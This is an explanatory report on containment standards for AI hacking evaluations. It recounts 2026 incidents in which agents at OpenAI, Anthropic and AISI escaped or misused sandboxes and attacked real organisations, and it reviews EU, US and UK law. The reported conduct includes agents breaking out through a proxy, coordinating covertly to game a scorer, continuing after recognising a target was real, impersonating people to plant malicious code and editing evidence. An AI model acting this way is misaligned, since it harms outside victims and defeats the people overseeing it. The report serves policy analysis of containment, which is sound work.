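# Should governments require containment standards for tests of AI hacking ability?

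## What is an AI hacking test, and what does containing it mean?

An AI hacking test, or cyber evaluation, measures how well an artificial intelligence model can attack computer systems. The tester gives the model a target, some tools and a goal, then leaves it to work alone, often for hours. A model set up to run commands and act on the results is called an agent. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models, and specialist contractors and government institutes also run cyber evaluations. In 2026, agents in several of these tests attacked real companies and people who had no part in them. Containment means the technical and organisational measures that keep a test's effects within its authorised targets.

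### One test from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines the most advanced models, published the results of a test called Zero Energy in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the target as the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Testers call such a network a cyber range. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It had separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, and software on its machines monitored them for malicious activity. AISI did not plant a way in for the AI agent to find.

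The agent started on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools. It could reach the range's network but had no login for it. AISI told the agent only its goal, which was to recover the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password. Recovering it would give the agent control of the Windows systems in the research zone.

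The model then works in a loop. It writes a command, a program runs the command inside a sandbox and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment for the agent's commands. In Inspect, the open-source testing framework that AISI publishes, the model itself runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect also stays outside and sends commands in at the model's request, so the sandbox limits what those commands can touch. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, gives up or uses up its allotted tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of two OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy, took a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 per run.

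Scoring can be all or nothing, as it was there, or by stages. An earlier AISI range called The Last Ones divides a corporate break-in into 32 steps across about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A run that stalls halfway therefore still shows how far the model got. Testers also repeat each task and average the results, because a single run is a poor guide. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of two models by government institutes from several countries, with ten attempts at each of 79 small hacking puzzles. One model had mixed results on 49% of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model did so on 57%. Repetition makes containment harder, because containment has to hold in every run.

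Each run leaves a transcript of the model's commands, their outputs and the reasoning the model wrote down. Human reviewers and other AI models search the transcripts for cheating, faults in the test and the causes of failure. Such faults are common even in careful work. AISI found that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy had let the model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the range and skip the outer machines it was supposed to break into first.

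### Why testers switch off safeguards

Commercial models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and they come with filters, often called classifiers, that block such requests or the answers to them. Cyber evaluators often disable these safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and an attacker who gets past the refusal can use the model's full skill. Getting past it can be quick. AISI's red team, the staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A test with the safeguards on is also useful, but it mostly measures the safeguards and leaves open how much the model could do without them.

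The argument for internet access runs the same way. A capable human attacker can download tools and look things up, so AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives realism as the reason for letting agents do so as well. Cutting the connection may distort the result. In the joint exercise, an automated scan of the transcripts flagged failed attempts to use the internet in almost every one of about 40 hard puzzles and in very few of the easy ones. (This doesn't prove that access would have helped. An agent stuck on a hard problem tries everything, the network included.)

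So the setup that best measures the limit of a model's ability also restrains the model least. AISI described both choices as common practice in the field when it disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people. It now wants staff to justify internet access case by case instead of granting it by default. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and by 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing under tighter controls. AISI evidently thinks narrower access can still give useful measurements.

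### Who runs the tests, and what the results decide

Developers can test a model's hacking ability before anyone else has access to it. OpenAI uses its test results to rate models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Models rated "High" could eventually help with complex intrusions or with exploits for previously unknown flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

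Third-party evaluators are organisations that test models developed by others. One is Irregular, a testing company that works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. AISI is another, with roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of about $10 million for 2026. Both belong to an international network whose ten members, listed in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), include Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

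AISI passes its test findings to developers, who use them to strengthen safeguards before a wider release. It does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also uses the findings, and after Zero Energy it told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A developer may also decide to hold a model back, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it kept its Mythos model from the public because it feared what the model could do to other people's networks. A test that understates a model's ability can therefore also cause harm, and any containment rule has to take that risk into account.

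### The parts of containment

AISI's sandboxing protocol divides isolation into three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model may call and whether it may execute code, host covers whether code in the sandbox can reach the machine that runs it, and network covers what the sandbox can connect to. A test can be strict on one axis without being strict on the others. Limits on tooling are weak by themselves. When Seah and colleagues withdrew the Python tool from their agents but left Python installed on the machine, the agents often ran it from the command line.

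Egress is network traffic that leaves the test environment. Egress control determines whether that traffic is blocked, limited to a short list of addresses, or allowed to go anywhere. In the AISI tests that went wrong in July 2026, the virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of the machines. But the agents reached outsiders over an ordinary internet connection.

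Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to accounts, and an agent can use any that it finds. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that his firm sees its agents try to get out onto the cloud container they run on, using keys they have access to. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, advises testers to limit permissions and issue short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly.

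Shutdown depends on monitoring, because staff have to notice a problem before they can stop a run. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had terminated every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring caught it, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

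The last part is authorised scope, meaning the systems the agent may touch and the actions it may take during a test. The other parts enforce this scope, which would otherwise be only wording in a prompt. In the July tests, the agents had no instruction to keep away from real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within its intended limits. AISI adds that agents went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so better prompts would not have been enough. The Australian agency likewise cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards.

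Containment has become harder as models have improved, because the skills that solve a cyber range, such as finding unknown flaws, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine, also defeat a sandbox. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task a model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next models improved faster than that. By December GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh stressing that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Zero Energy had no human defenders, which is also true of a sandbox that nobody monitors.

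### Breakout, misconfiguration and open access

News coverage tends to describe any agent that reaches the outside world as having escaped. The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), for instance, refers to agents that "slip out of controlled tests" and cites OpenAI and Anthropic together, although their failures were of different kinds and call for different remedies.

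OpenAI's case was a breakout, meaning that its models got through a barrier that was in place. They found and exploited an unknown flaw in a package-cache proxy, a server that keeps copies of software for other machines to install. From there, they got onto the internet and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*. The remedy is a stronger barrier, with fewer services exposed to the models and a second line of defence behind those services.

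In a misconfiguration, the sandbox is supposed to be isolated but is not. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, described the evaluations as misconfigured. An agent needs no special skill to get out of such a sandbox, and it may have little evidence that the machine it is attacking is not part of the exercise. A check before each run that the sandbox is closed would help.

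AISI staff deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but the agents used it for something else. No network barrier failed, and no network setting was wrong. The fault lay in the decision to allow access, which had been reasonable for weaker models, so the remedy concerns who makes such decisions, on what grounds, and how often they review them. A law that only required testers to use a sandbox would not have prevented this incident, because AISI used one and the agents did not break out of it.

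### What counts as a containment standard

A containment standard is a written set of containment measures that someone can check a test against. It is narrower than much of AI safety regulation. Release rules govern whether and how the public gets a model, but cyber evaluations often happen before release, on versions that no customer will ever use. Rules on the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, keep intruders from copying the model, whereas containment keeps an agent from acting outside its test environment. The two overlap when an agent escapes its sandbox and reaches the developer's own network. Rules on emergency shutdown deal with models that customers are already using. The Australian document also makes this last distinction, by excluding production environments.

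Such measures can differ greatly in force. Guidance is advice, and an organisation that ignores it breaks no rule. The NCSC tells organisations always to run agents in a "robust sandbox" and to be able to "pull the plug" at once, as Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports. A voluntary standard sets requirements that an outsider can assess, for those who choose to be held to them. CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security companies, has launched one for firms that test the security of AI systems, with independent assessment before accreditation. It covers the quality of those firms' testing, not the containment of an agent that attacks. A binding standard is enforceable by law, with a penalty or the loss of a permission for a breach. AISI has so far kept to the voluntary side. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to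 help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to mandate requirements.

A containment rule, binding or not, can be written in two ways. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure, such as blocking all outgoing traffic except to addresses on an approved list. A performance rule specifies the result, such as keeping all traffic from the test within the authorised scope. An inspector can check an address list in an afternoon, but the list doesn't protect against a flaw in a server that the agent is allowed to use, which is how OpenAI's agents got out. Prescribed measures also become outdated. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A performance rule stays relevant for longer because the required result doesn't change as agents improve. However,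 a failure comes to light only after an agent has reached somebody's system, unless the tester must first show with evidence that the barriers will hold.

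## What went wrong in the tests of 2026?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, but it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had been taking a cyber evaluation. Anthropic then searched its old test records and found that Claude had breached three more organisations from the test environment of Irregular, a contractor that OpenAI and Meta also used. AISI caught its own agents on 28 July. Each of these testers had relied on a false assumption about containment, though not always the same one.

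### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must turn a specified software flaw into a working attack and bring back a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol and to a research model it never meant to release, and the research model did most of the damage. Both ran without the filters that customers get. The agents got out through an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI had assumed they would use the server only to fetch packages, according to the technical report it published in August. The agents also used the server as a message board, although OpenAI meant each of them to work alone.

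Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. One agent started the main board on the evening of 8 July. More than 50 had joined within a few hours, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face.

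Many of these agents had tasks with no known solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were from that group. So the agents looked for ways to cheat, but accounts of what they wanted from Hugging Face differ. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes an attempt to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check. If so, the days of attacks on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

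OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents first reached arbitrary internet addresses through the package server on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of that activity around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the server down, and a day later responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

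Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board, although responders had found it a week earlier. This part of the story rests on OpenAI's own account because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the company handled the incident.

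Some of the first warnings came from training runs rather than tests of hacking ability. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet exercise could not open the files it needed, so it tried to attack the package server to get them. A containment standard for hacking tests alone would not have covered that run.

Sources give different dates for the intrusion because they cover different events. Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 9 to 13 July and includes every action the company could recover, including the agents' use of other organisations' systems on the way in. OpenAI dates the agents' internet access to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Its log puts the first leak of data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the first command an agent ran on one at 16:07. The break-in itself therefore lasted from Saturday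 11 July to Monday 13 July, which fits the statement in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder spread through its systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its internal network on 19 July, eight days after the first leak. The next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and the companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident.

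The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to a cluster, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. The agents also took over a test application that another company's customer was running in the cloud, and used it as a base. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool meant to catch them.

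The test's own controls did little to limit the damage. Hugging Face closed the holes and removed the intruder. Commercial AI models refused to help the company analyse the attack because their filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it used a model with openly available weights instead. The agents' narrow focus on the test also limited the damage, as an intruder that wanted to sell data or cause disruption could have done much more with the same access. Wijk and colleagues add that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, but they do not know why so many stopped then.

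Their investigation is the best outside check on OpenAI's account, but it has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

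### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts 141,006 runs and traces the three breaches to six of them. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had assumed that Irregular's environment was closed, and neither company discovered that it wasn't until the review.

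The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, Claude's written reasoning shows that it came to recognise the system as real, but it did not stop.

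In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One system belonged to a security company that scans such packages, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was not real, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026.

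In the third case, an unreleased research model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

No victim alerted Anthropic. The earliest incidents dated from April, roughly three months before the review, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected them. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began, found all three cases by the next day and started notifying the victims on 27 July. The harm was limited because the registry's security systems automatically removed the package and the research model stopped on its own, neither of which was part of the test's containment.

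Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models something false about their situation. That fairly describes how Claude first reached the real systems, but it fits the four Opus runs less well, since there the model carried on after it had worked out the truth. The newest of the three models behaved best, although it stopped only after it had broken in. Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into a pattern of three cases that nobody set up as an experiment.

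### One fault at a shared contractor

ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, named Irregular's environment as the place where their agents got out. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration there for giving its agents access to the public internet, and CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved. The OpenAI case is separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own environment. Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, but that is not evidence that a Google model reached anyone outside its test.

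According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the later disclosures all refer to the issue that one customer made public on 30 July, the date of Anthropic's post. Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that it had fixed it before that date. It therefore calls the cases "not materially separate incidents".

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disputed this in an interview with The Record. He argued that a shared root cause does not make a single incident. Elsewhere in the same post, Irregular links internet access to many incidents at several organisations. Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, so Irregular's phrase "a single evaluation scenario" can be right only if it means something broader, such as a common set-up behind several exercises.

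Both sides have a point, because they are counting different things. Irregular's statement is plausible as a claim about causes, since one open connection could produce every case that its customers reported. The three disclosures would then be evidence of one mistake, not of three careless developers. But Claude alone breached three organisations through that connection, and each had to repair its own systems. A regulator should count the fault once when measuring how often testers get containment wrong, and count every victim when measuring the harm.

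The shared fault also suggests that the industry does not check its contractors well enough. Anthropic reports that Irregular did not know about the open connection until the July review, so no other customer can have pointed it out before then. At least three developers sent powerful models into the environment, and apparently none of them established that it was closed. Developers who share a specialist contractor can all benefit from its expertise, but a single mistake can also affect them all.

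However, Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face breach or the runs at AISI. It also had no part in an incident, mentioned by ComplexDiscovery, that occurred when a firm called Frontier Security used AISI's benchmark software to test Kimi, a Chinese model.

### The runs at AISI

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It left internet access open because it assumed the agents would only download tools. AISI says it didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

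In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of a sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and posed as them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code.

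Runs that AISI treated as separate also affected one another, because stopping a run did not remove what it had left behind. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Something similar happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents based on a different model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left on the package server.

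Outsiders probably did more than AISI's controls to prevent harm in the three days before its security team noticed. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says a few actions had a limited effect. GitHub, which hosted the project, had to help clear up what the agent had left there. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

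AISI saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, which its own choices had partly created, and it cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, as the evidence was mixed when it published. This uncertainty matters less for containment than for judging the models, because the maintainer received the same messages whatever the agent believed.

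### Why the rates cannot be compared

AISI's tests had ten cases in 122 runs (8.2%). Mythos 5 accounted for nine cases in 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol for one in 35 (3%). The other five models had none in a combined 44 runs. Anthropic's tests had six cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The ratio between the two overall rates, nearly 2,000 to one, is not a meaningful measure of how dangerous AISI's tests were compared with Anthropic's.

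AISI and Anthropic counted different events. AISI included any unsanctioned action on the live internet, even a failed one, whereas Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The most serious attempts at AISI failed, so its count might be close to zero by Anthropic's measure.

The totals differ even more. All 122 of AISI's agents had an open connection. Anthropic searched all the runs in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access, and most of its cyber evaluations take place in environments that really are offline. An agent in a closed sandbox can't attack an outside company however badly it behaves, so including many such runs lowers the rate without showing that the model is safe. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of runs with a working connection, which would be the useful denominator.

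Comparing the two models within AISI's test is fairer, because both faced the same ranges, but it is still unreliable. Some agents picked up where others had left off, so the runs were not independent. Even if they had been, one case in 35 would fit a true rate from under 1% to about 15%, and nine in 43 would fit a rate from about 11% to 35%. AISI also does not say how many of each model's runs had faulty prompts.

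Projecting the rates forward would be even less reliable. A forecast would need the number of tests that developers and contractors run with an open connection, which nobody has published. It would also have to assume that models, tasks and controls stay as they were in July, but AISI and the developers have since changed their controls. Where agents can communicate, harm doesn't grow in proportion to the number of runs. At OpenAI, one agent's message board led to an attack by about 700 agents within three days. AISI claims only that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, which is enough to show that containment can fail at careful organisations but not to estimate how often.

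### The incidents by type

ComplexDiscovery reports that the law firm Lowenstein Sandler also found three failure modes in the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosures. The table sorts the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI by how the agents got onto the internet.

| Situation | Incident | Assumption that failed | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July | Agents would use a shared internal server only to fetch software packages | Agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems on 11–13 July and used other organisations' services on the way |
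| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's models in Irregular's environment, from April | The contractor's environment was offline | Claude broke into three organisations, and its malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| Misconfiguration | OpenAI's and Meta's models in Irregular's environment | The contractor's environment was offline | Agents reached the public internet |
| Open access | AISI's cyber range runs, 25–28 July | Agents would use the internet only to download tools | Agents tried to deceive real people and plant malicious code; AISI found no resulting harm |

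## Which rules already cover these tests?

The main AI laws in the EU, the US and the UK do not specify how testers must contain an agent. They mostly impose duties on companies that put models on the market, but the agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 were being tested. Some of those duties begin during development, however, and the older law on hacking, negligence and nuisance applies whether or not a company plans to release the model. How well a rule protects outsiders depends on whether it applies before release, prescribes containment and binds third-party evaluators, and on how soon someone must report an escape.

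### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models. Article 55 requires them to carry out adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, which mainly means keeping intruders out.

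Most of this seems not to apply to a cyber evaluation, because Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market, though not "testing in real world conditions". Some legal experts conclude that the Act does not cover models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The same news story quotes a Commission official who agrees that the rules don't apply during a test, but says they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

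The Act's wording supports arguments on both sides. It defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI meant its test to stay inside one, so the escape is hard to describe as a trial that OpenAI conducted. But a duty to assess risks from development would achieve little if it began only at release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also covers only what happens before a model reaches the market, so it is hard to apply when customers can already use the model under test.

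If the official is right, the Act still does little to prevent an escape, because its rules would apply to a developer with a weak sandbox only once the sandbox failed.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can show that they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta declined when the Code came out. The safety and security chapter lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that signatories must evaluate, so in effect it requires hacking tests. It mentions sandboxing models to guard against their copying out their own weights or committing sabotage, but it has no set of containment measures to protect outsiders from a cyber evaluation.

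The Code is more exact about reporting. Signatories must make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, or within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a short deadline does little to help victims if the tester isn't watching its own agents. OpenAI took more than a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest breach.

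Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. She also described using outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, but the requirement for independent evaluators comes from the Code, which allows exceptions. Both duties fall on the provider, so a contractor such as Irregular owes the AI Office no report under Article 55.

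### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. A developer of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 therefore applies to at least some work before release, but it sets no minimum for containment and lets the developer choose the measures. If the developer promises sealed sandboxes, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of that promise.

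Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow: loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach was far below those thresholds.

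One other part of the definition might fit. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception might not apply. To cover the attack by about 700 agents, a regulator would still have to show that the agents' misuse of the package server amounted to deceiving the company, which is an awkward argument.

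New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows the same model of published frameworks but gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 also covers developers of advanced models. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the outside bodies that verify and audit AI systems, so they affect who checks a developer's claims more than how a test is contained. SB 53 applies to companies that train models, not to contractors that only test them.

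### Voluntary arrangements in Washington and London

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, before the July escapes. It led to a voluntary scheme in which the government tests the hacking ability of new models. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* reports that the government can have access for up to 30 days before release and can name "trusted partners" to receive early access. That access comes with protections for confidentiality and cybersecurity, and against insiders. These would keep a model from leaking but would not necessarily keep an agent out of other people's computers. The framework document is not public and its thresholds are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers containment.

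The scheme could even add to the risk, because it means more testers run more tests on unreleased models. Its supporters reply that a voluntary scheme now is better than a mandatory one years late. That is a reasonable defence of government testing, but it doesn't address how the government contains its own tests.

On 29 September, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House. Irregular did not sign. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". Those controls could include containment, but the commitment is too broad for an inspector to use it to fail a test.

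In the UK, AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He was giving evidence on 8 July, before OpenAI's disclosure and AISI's own incident, about whether developers should have to submit models for testing. Requiring them to do so would not by itself make the tests safer. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill aims to secure essential services and suppliers such as data centres and managed service providers, and running a cyber evaluation does not by itself put an organisation in those groups. AISI made its July incident public, though no AI statute required it to.

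### Hacking law when no person chose the victim

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US hacking statute. Its central offences require someone to access a computer "intentionally" and "without authorization". Hugging Face gave the agents no authorisation, but a prosecutor must also show that a person or company intended the access. Justice Department policy requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack practice targets. KQED reports that the models had instructions to hack but none to break into another company's servers.

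Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also introduces a person who can form criminal intent. A company can sometimes be held responsible for an employee's crime, but software cannot commit a crime for its owner to be held responsible for. When Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and carried on, its written reasoning would have been damning evidence against a human hacker, but no established rule treats that reasoning as Anthropic's knowledge. Sokhansanj (2026) suggests in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

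Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that switching off safeguards while leaving a route to the internet could fall under a CFAA offence covering someone who "recklessly causes damage". But that offence also requires that the person "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so prosecutors would still have to prove that the unauthorized access was intentional, even if the damage was only reckless.

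The two cited precedents have the same weakness. Both defendants meant their software to reach other people's machines, while OpenAI wanted its agents to stay where they were. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and did more damage than he had planned. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote update that caused unintended damage to a car.

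Each escape makes it easier to argue that a company knew its agents might get out. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that only the first company could claim not to have known what its agents might do. OpenAI's position is weaker still because it had warnings before the attack. But knowing that agents might get out is different from intending them to enter Hugging Face. Above the Law argued that the test lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness because it followed industry practice and OpenAI had tried to contain it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's cybercrime section, said he would not look to a CFAA charge under the current statute.

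The June executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to gain illegal access, but it cannot remove the intent requirement that Congress wrote into the offence. The CFAA also lets victims sue if they can show a violation of the statute, but it bars such suits over the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A developer sued over a faulty test environment would probably argue that this exclusion applies.

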